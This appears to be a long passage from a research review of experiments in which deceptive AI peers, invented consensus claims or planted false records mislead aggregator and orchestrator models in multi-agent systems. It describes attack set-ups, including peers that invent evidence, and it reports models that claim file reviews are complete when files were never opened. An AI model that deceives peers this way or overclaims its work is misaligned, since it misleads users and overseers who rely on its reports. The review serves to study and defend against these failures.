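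Ko and colleagues also told deceptive peers to present themselves as trustworthy experts, to argue logically or to appeal to emotion. Their main results are for three deceptive peers, so they don't show how much style adds to the influence of a single peer. All three styles lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to seven points, but had no effect when the story contained the answer. On MMLU-Pro, the expert and logical styles worked best. None of the three styles made the deceptive peers more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and some made them less effective.

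### A claim that other models agree

An aggregator may also give weight to agreement that it can't check. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested this with three newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No other model took part. The prompt only stated that a team of named AI models would review the answer and had already agreed on one, which was wrong.

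The task was to find an ID code by linking three facts scattered through a log. Every prompt began with a wrong ID, presented as a preliminary guess. The background text came from three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge), but the models didn't have to solve the benchmarks' problems. With 100 texts from each benchmark and 25 combinations of reviewers, the three models produced 22,500 answers.

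| Model and background text | Accuracy with no reviewers | Two reviewers said to agree | Five reviewers said to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 59% | 76% |
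| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 50% | 51% |

When the prompt included the wrong ID but didn't attribute it to reviewers, the models adopted it at most 2% of the time. When the prompt attributed it to two reviewers, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 46% to 74% of answers, depending on the background text. Claude adopted it once in 7,500 answers. All three were leading models of similar age, so a model's susceptibility to this kind of pressure can't be guessed from its general ability.

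Five reviewers usually did less damage than two. Shehata and Li propose a formula in which a model's resistance decays exponentially as social pressure increases, and each reviewer adds pressure. They point out that the mix of named models changed along with the number of reviewers, so the table neither directly tests the formula nor supports it.

These experiments don't measure the effect of one wrong peer. When the prompt named a single reviewer, it contained no statement that the reviewer had endorsed the wrong ID. Accuracy changed by only a few points in most of these cases. The large exception was GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge text, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong ID in just 7% of those answers, so most of its failures had some other cause.

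Shehata and Li defend using static text on the grounds that a live peer's message also reaches a model as text in its prompt. But a live panel would normally give the aggregator separate answers with reasons, and if only one peer was wrong, the others would contradict it. The experiment is closer to a case where a deceptive peer writes "the other models have already confirmed this" and the aggregator can't check.

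Shehata and Li also report that GPT-5.4 worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one. Their main example uses SWE-bench text and a claimed agreement between Claude and GPT. A judge model scored GPT-5.4's written reasoning from 1 to 5 by how many of the three linked facts it cited. The scores averaged 3.55, which they convert to 71%. Yet only 21% of the final answers were right, and GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong ID in 76% of them. With no reviewers, the average score was 4.94 and every answer was right.

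The reasoning evidently still contained much of the evidence for the right answer. But the 71% is an average score for citing facts, not the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 found the right ID. The model could cite two of the three facts without ever finding it, so subtracting 21% from 71% doesn't measure how often the model found the right answer but stated another.

The score is also uninformative when a model doesn't write out its working. On GAIA text with no reviewers, GPT-5.4 scored 1.07 out of 5 even though it got every answer right. Shehata and Li accept that the comparison makes sense only where the model normally shows its working.

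### Order in the prompt

Ko and colleagues shuffled the peers' responses, so their results don't measure the effect of order. Shehata and Li varied the order in which the prompt named the reviewers. On GAIA text, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when Claude came before GPT and 61% of the time when GPT came first. This was the largest gap among 18 such pairs, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs.

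Position by itself had no consistent effect. In another 18 comparisons, each with three reviewers, moving one reviewer from first to second place changed accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points. The effect depended on which model came first. Putting Claude first lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while putting Gemini or GPT first raised it by 8.8 and 4.7 points, respectively. Shehata and Li infer that Claude's name carries more authority, which gives Claude more influence in the first position.

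These were lists of names in a sentence, and an aggregator that reads five full arguments might respond to order differently, especially if the prompt is long.

### Kinship and the "Inverse-Wisdom Law"

An aggregator may be more likely to accept an answer from a model of its own family. In *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, Shehata and Li (2026) go further. They argue that some models favour their own family's errors over other models' corrections, and that adding more agents to a group dominated by such a model makes its errors more stable.

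They tested chains of three agents, using the same three models and three benchmarks as in their other paper. The first agent's answer contained a planted wrong ID. A second agent, the auditor, reviewed that answer, and a third, the synthesizer, read both and wrote the final answer. The synthesizer was an aggregator with two peers, one of which was always wrong. They tested twelve arrangements of the models on the three benchmarks, for a total of 12,804 runs.

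On GAIA, when Gemini made the original error and Claude audited it, the audit was correct about 99% of the time. A Gemini synthesizer still repeated the error in 91.7% of runs, compared with 23.9% for a Claude synthesizer. Shehata and Li treat this gap as evidence of family loyalty. But replacing Gemini with Claude changes both the model writing the answer and the peer it is related to, so Gemini may simply be worse at synthesis.

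A fairer test keeps the auditor and synthesizer the same and changes only the source of the error. The paper's results allow 15 such comparisons. The synthesizer repeated its own family's error more often than another family's in nine and less often in six, which is not much better than chance.

| Synthesizer | Auditor | Source of the error | Final error rate on GAIA | On Multi-Challenge | On SWE-bench |
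|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | 94.0% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini | Gemini | GPT | 77.1% | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT | GPT | GPT | 22.9% | 32.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT | GPT | Claude | 18.3% | 26.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT | Claude | GPT | 31.2% | 34.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT | Claude | Claude | 36.5% | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude | Claude | Claude | 24.3% | 4.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude | Claude | Gemini | 23.9% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
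| Claude | Gemini | Claude | 33.2% | 28.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude | Gemini | Gemini | 86.7% | 88.3% | 54.2% |

Gemini's results fit the claim of same-family bias in all three of its comparisons. GPT's results are mixed, and Claude had its highest error rates when both of its peers were Gemini, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Gemini also repeated errors that came from GPT. In one arrangement, a GPT auditor corrected another GPT model's error every time, but the Gemini synthesizer still repeated the error in 60.9% of runs.

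The mathematics behind the "law" has a more basic problem. Let B be the probability that the auditor is right, τ the probability that the synthesizer errs after a correct audit, and σ the probability that it errs after a wrong one. The overall error rate is then

σ(1 − B) + τB

For the all-Gemini chain on Multi-Challenge, the auditor was right in 51.5% of runs, but the final answer was always wrong. The synthesizer therefore erred whether or not the audit was correct, so τ and σ should both be 100%. With those values, the formula gives the observed error rate of 100%.

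The paper instead lists τ as 51.5% and σ as 48.5%. These are shares of all runs, and in all 36 rows of the paper's results they add up to the total error rate, apart from rounding. Using them in the formula counts the auditor's accuracy twice and gives 0.485 × 0.485 + 0.515 × 0.515, or about 50%. Shehata and Li explain the gap between 50% and 100% with an "attention latch factor" of 2, which they call a universal limit, but the gap disappears when the formula uses the correct probabilities.

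The same mistake affects another of the paper's findings, that GPT-5.4 goes along with a wrong audit six times as often on harder tasks (46.0%, up from 7.5%). Dividing each benchmark's rate by its share of wrong audits gives about 95% on Multi-Challenge, 95% on GAIA and 91% on SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 was about equally likely to follow a wrong audit on all three, and the reported rate rose because more of the audits were wrong.

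The experiments also used only chains of exactly three agents, so they don't show what happens when more agents join. The scoring was crude. It counted an error if the planted ID appeared in the final answer, unless a text filter classified the answer as rejecting that ID. Shehata and Li checked this method against a judge model for only one arrangement. If the filter missed some rejections, the error rates would be too high, especially for a model that tends to name a wrong answer before rejecting it.

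Their claimed-consensus experiments don't show a consistent family effect either. On SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 was right 29% of the time when all five reviewers were GPT and 47% when all five were Claude. On GAIA text the order reversed, with 62% for GPT reviewers and 43% for Claude reviewers.

Ko and colleagues also suggest that a deceptive peer is more persuasive when it comes from the same model family as the aggregator. With three deceptive peers, Qwen2.5 14B did more damage than GPT-4o to a Qwen2.5 7B aggregator on three of four task sets. With one deceptive peer, Qwen2.5 14B did more damage on one set, GPT-4o did more on two, and they tied on the other. For a single wrong peer, the evidence so far gives developers more reason to test how a candidate aggregator handles bad answers than to worry about whether it shares a family with its peers.

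## Experiments that place one deceptive model in a panel

In Ko and colleagues' experiments, one deceptive peer out of five usually lowered the aggregator's accuracy by only a few percentage points. Wolf and colleagues ran similar tests on Mixture of Agents in March 2025 and found drops ranging from one point to about fifty. The smallest and largest drops came from different set-ups, and the 48.5-point drop reported in the paper's abstract came from its most vulnerable panel.

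### The reading test

Wolf and colleagues used a 3-3-1 system, with two layers of three peers followed by an aggregator. They mainly used WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B as the peers in both layers, and Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator. All three are open models from 2024.

The questions came from QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them short stories. Wolf and colleagues used 500 questions labeled as hard. Each question has four options, and the passages average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words.

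The aggregator received the question, the options and the three second-layer responses, but not the passage. Without the passage or any peers, Llama 70B got 46.2% of the questions right and Mixtral got 37.9%. Random guessing would give 25%.

The peers had the passage, and the honest ones also had the right answer marked in their prompts. Their instructions were to give hints and explanations that led towards the answer without stating it. The aggregator therefore had to work out from each text which option the peer favoured, rather than simply count answers.

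Wolf and colleagues tested two kinds of deceptive peer. A *promoter* had the same instructions as an honest peer, but its prompt marked a wrong option as correct. It had no instruction to mislead anyone, so it resembles a peer working from bad data. An *opposer* had instructions to argue for the wrong option and against the right one, and it didn't have to keep to the passage.

Besides accuracy, the paper reports three other measures:

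- The deception success rate is the share of questions on which the aggregator picked the deceptive peer's option.
- The recovery rate is the share of questions that the aggregator got wrong without a panel but right with one.
- The deception corruption rate is, by the paper's definition, the share of right answers that deceptive peers turned into wrong ones.

The published corruption rates don't fit that definition. In one test with a small aggregator and three opposers, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, so at least 76% of the right answers became wrong, yet the paper reports a corruption rate of 40.8%. The aggregator picked the opposers' option on 40.5% of the questions, so the rate probably counts only right answers that changed to that option. Accuracy is therefore a safer measure of the total harm.

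In the tests with a single deceptive peer, the overturn rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The deceptive peer was always in the second layer, and the other two peers there had the right answer in their prompts, so the majority was always right. Every wrong final answer therefore overturned a correct majority, and the rescue rate does not apply.

### From a one-point loss to a 48-point loss

When every peer had the whole passage and Llama 70B was the aggregator, an all-honest panel scored 97.4%. One promoter lowered the score to 96.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and one opposer lowered it to 87.8%. The overturn rates were therefore 3.6% and 12.2%, although the aggregator also got 2.6% of the questions wrong when every peer was honest.

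Wolf and colleagues then made the panel more vulnerable. They split the passage so that each peer saw only its own excerpt, withheld the first layer's responses from the deceptive peer, and replaced the Llama aggregator with Mixtral. This table gives the accuracy with one deceptive peer.

| Aggregator | Passage | Deceptive peer saw the first layer's responses | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
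| Llama 70B | whole | yes | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 70B | split | yes | 93.2% | 80.2% |
| Llama 70B | split | no | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| Mixtral | split | yes | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| Mixtral | split | no | 70.2% | 44.3% |

In the last row, the opposer lowered accuracy to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that Mixtral scored with no passage and no peers. The aggregator overturned a correct majority on more than half of the questions. The paper describes the same drop as 48.5% in one place and 53% in another, both meaning percentage points, because it gives two scores for the honest version of this panel, 92.8% and 97.2%.

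One of the paper's examples shows how splitting the passage weakens the honest models. The question is which word doesn't describe Broderick, an Earthman in a story about the takeover of another planet. The right answer is "selfish". None of the three first-layer peers could find Broderick in its excerpt, and two of them asked for more information.

In the second layer, one honest peer pointed to "selfish". The other described Broderick as arguably manipulative but didn't choose an option. The opposer argued that "manipulative" was the wrong word for him because he was open about his methods. The aggregator chose "manipulative". The honest peers outnumbered the opposer two to one, but only one of them had made a clear case.

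### Removing the deceptive peer

Some of this harm could have come from losing the information in one peer's excerpt, since a deceptive peer doesn't report honestly on its part of the passage. To test this, Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive peer's response and gave the aggregator only the two honest ones.

| Aggregator and deceptive peer | With the deceptive response | Without it | Gain in points |
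|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, promoter | 82.6% | 97.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 70B, opposer | 68.5% | 94.0% | 25.5 |
| Mixtral, promoter | 70.2% | 96.4% | 26.2 |
| Mixtral, opposer | 44.3% | 89.4% | 45.1 |

Accuracy returned almost to the level of an honest panel, so the missing excerpt caused very little of the loss. The harm came from the deceptive argument, which competed with the honest hints and could not be checked by the aggregator.

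But the two remaining peers still had the right answer in their prompts, so losing an excerpt could hardly hurt them. In a working system, the excluded peer might be the only one that had read the relevant pages.

The removal test also shows roughly how much these scores vary. Removing the deceptive response leaves the same two honest peers, whichever kind of deceptive peer was there before, so the Mixtral scores of 96.4% and 89.4% should be about equal. They differ by seven points, much more than the reported standard errors would suggest. The default settings in *Robust Mixture-of-Agents*, the code that Wolf and colleagues published, add some randomness to the models' wording, and one batch of hints may have been clearer than another. A difference of two or three points in the paper therefore means little, but a fall of 48 points is far larger than this seven-point gap.

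### Position, number and size

Wolf and colleagues studied the effect of position with three deceptive peers at a time, using the whole passage and the Llama 70B aggregator.

| Position of the three deceptive peers | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Second layer, with the first layer's responses | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| Second layer, without those responses | 32.0% | 9.0% |

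When the deceptive peers filled the second layer, the aggregator read only their responses. It still answered 87.2% of the questions correctly when these peers were promoters that had seen the honest first-layer responses, but accuracy fell to 32.0% when the promoters had not seen them. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the honest responses made the promoters' own texts less misleading.

More surprisingly, opposers in the first layer led the aggregator to pick their option on 69.5% of the questions, although it read only the responses of the second-layer peers. Those peers were all honest and had the passage, and their prompts marked the right answer, yet they must have passed on much of the deceptive argument. The paper doesn't report results for a single deceptive peer in the first layer.

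Accuracy fell as the number of deceptive peers rose. It was 96.4% with one promoter, 78.6% with three, 61.6% with four and 27.2% with six. With the same numbers of opposers, it was 87.8%, 39.2%, 29.4% and 8.2%.

These panels also differed in where the deceptive peers were. The panel with three had two in the first layer and one in the second, so the aggregator still read two honest responses and one deceptive one, as it did with a single deceptive peer. Even so, adding the two deceptive peers to the first layer lowered accuracy by 48.6 points.

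Larger aggregators resisted deception better on this test. With one opposer and the whole passage, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 71.8%, the 70-billion version 87.8% and the 405-billion version 91.8%. With honest peers, all three scored between 97% and 99%, and the smallest scored slightly higher than the middle one. A developer who tested these aggregators only with honest peers would see no reason to pay for a larger one.

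### How the design affects the reading results

The aggregator had no access to the evidence, so the test measures how well a model judges other models' arguments when it can't check them. Many real systems give their aggregators only summaries, and *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests newer models under that condition.

Marking the right answer for the honest peers made their hints more reliable than those of ordinary peers, which should have helped the aggregator. It also raised the honest panel's score to about 97%, which left more room for a large drop. A panel that had to work out the answers itself would start lower and might lose fewer points, but could end up with a worse score.

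The rule against stating the answer probably helped the deceptive peer. In a normal panel, the aggregator would have seen that two peers chose one option and one chose another. Here, a vague hint from an honest peer could easily have less influence than a firm argument from the deceptive one. The aggregator was also instructed on this test to take the responses into account, without any warning that some might be wrong.

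These features make it hard to compare the results with a vote. If the peers had voted for the options marked in their prompts, the two honest ones would always have won and the vote would have scored 100%, but only because Wolf and colleagues had supplied the answers. The experiment shows that an aggregator can overturn a majority that is certain to be right, but not whether a vote among ordinary peers would have been more accurate.

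### Open-ended answers

The second test used all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark on which Mixture of Agents became known. The deceptive model was told to argue that the other responses were wrong and allowed to invent evidence. This time the aggregator had the standard Mixture of Agents instructions, including the warning about bad responses.

The system had a length-corrected win rate of 49.2% when Llama 405B was an honest peer in the second layer, and 37.9% when Llama 405B was deceptive instead. The aggregator, Llama 70B, scores 38.1% by itself, so the deceptive peer eliminated the benefit of having a panel.

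That conclusion depends on the correction for length. Without it, the deceptive model lowered the panel's win rate against the reference answers from 60.2% to 48.1%, still nine points above the 39.1% that Llama 70B scores alone. Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so the corrected figures are probably a better measure of quality.

Llama 405B also did more harm than the other deceptive peers. With Mixtral in that position, deception lowered the panel's win rate by 4.5 points, from 48.3% to 43.8%, which was still higher than the single model's. Wolf and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more dangerous when deceptive. Their results support this for the 405B model, but the small Llama 8B lowered the win rate by 7.0 points, more than the much larger Mixtral did.

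A larger aggregator gave little protection on this benchmark. One deceptive Mixtral lowered the win rate by 6.2 points with the 8B aggregator and by 4.5 points with both the 70B and 405B aggregators. With the 70B aggregator, a second deceptive peer lowered the win rate to 38.1%, and a third lowered it to 24.7%.

Two of the paper's examples show how invented evidence can end up in the final answer. In one, the user asked what soil suits a cactus. The honest peers recommended soil that drains well, while the deceptive peer cited an invented expert and invented studies to argue that cacti prefer clay and silt. The aggregator called the matter "a topic of ongoing debate" and suggested a compromise that included some clay and silt, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the well-drained soil.

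Another user had 12 eggs, dropped two, ate five and asked how many were left. The deceptive model argued for 5.8, counting salvageable egg and the value of the shells. The aggregator correctly answered five, but it mentioned the invented finding that 30% of a dropped egg's contents stay intact, while calling it irrelevant. The win rate reflects a judge model's preferences, so we can't tell from its fall how often such inventions reached the user.

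### Tests with newer models

The 2026 studies of deceptive peers all use different designs, so none is a direct replication. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) comes closest. Three fairly small models, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, discussed each question for three rounds. Stan and Napoletano then compared a majority vote with a Mixture of Agents aggregator, the stronger GPT-4.1 mini. They instructed the deceptive peers to argue for plausible wrong answers without revealing their deception.

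| Questions | Deceptive peers out of three | Majority vote | Mixture of Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 0 | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| True-or-false claims | 1 | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| True-or-false claims | 2 | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 1 | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 2 | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1 | 67.1% | 73.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2 | 43.3% | 66.1% |

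On the true-or-false claims, one deceptive peer lowered the scores of the aggregator and the vote by about 16 points each. With only three peers, a vote has little protection against one bad member. With one deceptive peer, the aggregator did six points worse than the vote on the medical questions and six points better on general knowledge. The aggregator was a stronger model than any of the peers, so it may have been able to answer many of the general-knowledge questions without their help.

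With two deceptive peers, the aggregator beat the vote on all three kinds of question, as we would expect when the majority is usually wrong. The peers didn't vote independently, though, because they had read each other's messages. Stan and Napoletano found that deceptive peers persuaded some honest ones to change sides.

Much newer models also do badly when the evidence is split. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. In each run, five copies of one model received different parts of a story in which characters move an object. Together, the parts contained enough information to work out where the object ended up. The copies exchanged reports, discussed the story for three rounds and then voted, with no aggregator.

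When all five models were honest, a majority chose the right location in 72.5% of 360 runs. When one of the two models that had seen the final move gave a false account, the figure fell to 14.2%. Both figures exclude that model's vote and require three of the other four to agree. In about half of the failures under deception, a majority agreed on the false location, and the rest ended without a majority.

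About 85% of the eventual gap between the honest and deceptive runs appeared as soon as the models read each other's first reports, before any discussion. This matters for aggregators because they also read reports without discussing them. In a further test with GPT-5.5, three extra copies only read the finished discussion, much as an aggregator would. These readers chose the false place less often than the participants did, but were no better at finding the right one. A majority of the readers chose the false place in 18 of 120 stories and the right one in 32, compared with 51 and 31 for the participants.

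Yan and colleagues also ran a fairer version of the removal test, in which nobody had the answers in advance. The other GPT-5.5 copies found the right place in 93 of 120 stories when the model that would have lied said nothing, but in only 37 when it gave its false report and then left. Its silence did little harm because an honest model had also seen the final move. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so allowing more might give better results.

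A small effect on each decision can also add up. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents discuss and vote on every move in chess games against a computer opponent. They scored the final positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Over 20 games, the honest group's median score was +198, compared with 0 for one agent playing alone. With one deceptive member, the group's median was −284.5, a losing position.

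With the deceptive member, the group still chose the best move on 61.5% of turns, down from 69.1%, but the effects of mistakes accumulate over a chess game. Replacing the deceptive member with a weak but honest player gave a median of +91, which didn't differ significantly from the honest group's result. The −284.5 result is close to a worst case, since Le Mercier and colleagues had used an automated search to find damaging strategies. An earlier, less refined set of strategies gave −116.

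Several other studies found milder effects. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), one deceptive agent out of three lowered accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions by 2.9 to 10 points, depending on how the system connected the agents. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from 2025. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 70 questions, which would make the smallest loss two questions and the largest seven.

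In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five specialised versions of the older Qwen2.5 7B. Average performance across ten benchmarks fell by at most 4.8% when the models debated and 7.1% when they gave each other feedback. In systems that sent each question to a single model, the worst falls were 21.7% and 35.0%. If such a system picks the malicious model, there is no other answer to contradict it.

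The task may explain some of the mild results. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of models ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or at sea. One member started with the worst possible ranking and had instructions to sabotage the team, but the team's result hardly changed. The paper suggests that the members compromised between their rankings, which diluted the saboteur's extreme one. Compromising also kept these teams from making full use of their best member's knowledge.

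## When the aggregator sees reports but not the evidence

An aggregator that can't open the source can still compare its peers' reports, as the aggregator had to do in Wolf and colleagues' split-passage test. If only one peer has read the source, the aggregator has nothing to compare that peer's report with. This can easily happen when an orchestrator divides up the work, as in the lease example, where only one sub-agent read the amendments.

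In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (November 2026), Keegan Wang and Anantika Mannby tested a simple chain of this kind, then two commercial coding agents that delegate reading to sub-agents.

### One worker and no competing peer

The questions came from 180 short fictional passages. In one passage, Kessa Lorn designed a treaty and Kessa Cole surveyed a road, and the question is which of them designed the treaty. The facts are invented, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

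In the chain, an attacker model tried to talk a worker model into the wrong answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which saw neither the passage nor the attacker's argument. This table gives the aggregators' error rates.

| Aggregator | Questions | Honest worker | Attacked worker | Attacked worker, aggregator has the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 150 | 0% | 98.0% | 0% |
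| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 0% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 150 | 0% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 150 | 0% | 95.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 150 | 0% | 94.7% | 0% |

The attacker misled the worker in 757 of 780 runs, and the aggregator repeated the mistake in 751 of them. In the 23 runs where the worker was not misled, the aggregator was always right. When the same five aggregator models could read the passage, they made no errors in 780 runs, although the attacker misled the workers as often as before.

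These figures measure evidence access rather than how an aggregator handles a panel, because the chain had only one worker. Code that returned the worker's answer unchanged would have made 757 errors, six more than the aggregators did. An aggregator with a single plausible report about an invented treaty has no reason to give a different answer, so we can learn little about its judgement from the high error rates. The overturn rate doesn't apply, since there was no correct majority to overturn.

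The experiment shows that a stronger aggregator can't make up for the missing passage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 did no better in the chain than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the attacker could not mislead them directly.

Another test in the paper varied access to the passage more directly. Thirteen models first answered from the passage, then received a message in which a supposed expert cited a source for the other answer. With the passage still visible, twelve of the models never switched to the wrong answer in 180 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model, switched on half of them. When the researchers removed the passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 179 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 112, while GPT-5.5 was still never wrong. The expert did not cause all of Gemini's errors, because Gemini got 45 questions wrong without the passage even when nobody contradicted it.

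### Delegating to a weaker reader

The paper's main experiment used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each question came with a folder that included the genuine record and one or more false records that contradicted it. Most of the false records contained signs that a careful reader could notice.

The orchestrator was Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It searched the files itself, delegated the search to a cheaper and weaker sub-agent (Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Terra), or delegated it to another copy of its own model. In some conditions, Wang and Mannby also ran the weaker model alone. The table gives the number of errors in 180 runs, and a dash marks a condition they did not run.

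| System and type of false record | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator delegates to the weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, mixed set | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, single note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, single note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, repeated claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Codex, mixed set | 99 | – | 122 | – |
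| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, correction without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |

In the first three rows, the orchestrator made almost no errors when it read the files itself or delegated to an equally capable model, but many when it delegated to the weaker model. Delegation caused no errors when the folder contained no false records. The harm therefore came from having a weaker model read misleading files.

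The researchers' own test program gave a similar result. When several files repeated the same false claim, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4 errors in 180 with another Opus 4.6 as its sub-agent. It made 98 errors with GPT-4o mini, 118 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

Several conditions in the remaining rows show little or no effect. Codex ignored a repeated false claim whether or not it delegated. But it accepted the false correction 172 times when it read the files itself, so a weaker sub-agent could add few errors. According to the paper's summary, strong orchestrators made almost no errors in over 1,000 runs when they searched the files themselves, but this count covers only four conditions. Across all eleven conditions in the paper's results, including two from the test program, they were wrong in 686 of 2,340 runs, or 29%.

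The set-up also forced the orchestrator to delegate. In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby removed the orchestrator's file-reading tools, and in Codex they told it not to read the files and checked each run. An orchestrator in ordinary use could open a suspicious file, or it might not delegate at all. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Opus 5 appears not to start sub-agents unless the user asks. The attack failed in a code repository, where the orchestrator could check a claim with one quick search.

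### What a report leaves out

Claude Code records what a sub-agent sends back, so the researchers could compare the files with the reports. When Opus 5 read the mixed set itself, it pointed out in all 180 runs that the false record lacked provenance (information about where it came from). Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 runs.

With the mixed set, Opus gave the wrong answer after 22% of the reports that included the warning (21 of 96) and 64% of those that didn't. The omission doesn't account for all of these errors, because Opus was wrong much more often after reports that included the warning than when it read the same record itself (1 of 180 runs). It also doesn't explain the errors with the single note, where Haiku's reports left out the warning even more often (125 of 180 runs), but Opus's error rates with and without it (7% and 13%) didn't differ significantly.

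Wang and Mannby hypothesize that an orchestrator has no occasion to check when it delegates. With the mixed set, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 tool steps when it read the files and 3.2 when it delegated. The experiment can't confirm the hypothesis, because an orchestrator without file tools has fewer useful steps to take anyway.

Summaries lose qualifications even when nobody has planted anything false. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations that contained facts along with phrases limiting their use, such as "not confirmed" or "do not include in the final report". They scored how well these phrases survived, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept word for word). The score was about 0.80 when summaries could be any length and 0.57 when they were limited to 25 words, while the facts survived almost completely in both cases. An aggregator that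 reads such a summary may therefore mistake a guess for an established fact.

The loss grows when one summary is based on another, as can happen in a system with several layers. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had eight copies of a model play a game with hidden rules one after another, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Depending on the model, the notes failed to pass on 19% to 48% of what a single player gained from remembering all its games. The length limit caused only part of this loss. In the games with the largest losses, 70% to 82% of the loss disappeared when each note's writer could read the records of all earlier games, even though the notes did not get longer.

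A sub-agent may also fail to report that its search went wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions that required web searches, such as the release years of five books. The orchestrator and its sub-agents ran on the same model, and the orchestrator received only the sub-agents' final answers. When a website blocked a page, a single model that searched for itself got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 52% to 54% for systems that delegated the searches.

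On facts too recent for the models to know already, a single model scored 75% on average, and an orchestrator that had to delegate scored 66%. Delegating to an equal did no harm in the Claude Code experiment, but those sub-agents searched a small folder and never ran into a blocked page. The web searches also gave the orchestrator more chances to cause errors itself. One GPT-5 orchestrator was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, but asked its sub-agent about a song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

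Stojanovska and colleagues instructed sub-agents to report blocked pages, but this helped only one of the two models they tried it with. On questions about economic growth, GPT-5's score with forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored by itself. gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 73% to 64%.

A model can also report work it never did. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review collections of files and checked which files the models, or any sub-agents they started, had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, at least one file was left unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the model either claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. In a separate experiment, requiring models to use sub-agents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, were still misleading.

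The tasks were demanding by design, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use. The rates also describe reports to a user, but an orchestrator has the same difficulty as the user if it can't see the record of what the sub-agent did. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

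### The same text as a report and as a message

Wang and Mannby also tested whether a false text has more influence when it comes from a sub-agent than from a peer. They changed only how the text reached the model. Models adopted the false answer in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when the text arrived as a sub-agent's search result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer.

The second figure comes from few runs, but the gap is too large to be chance alone. Models may treat the result of a tool call as data and a peer's message as an opinion. If so, an orchestrator could be easier to mislead than an aggregator that reads the same words in a panel of labelled answers.

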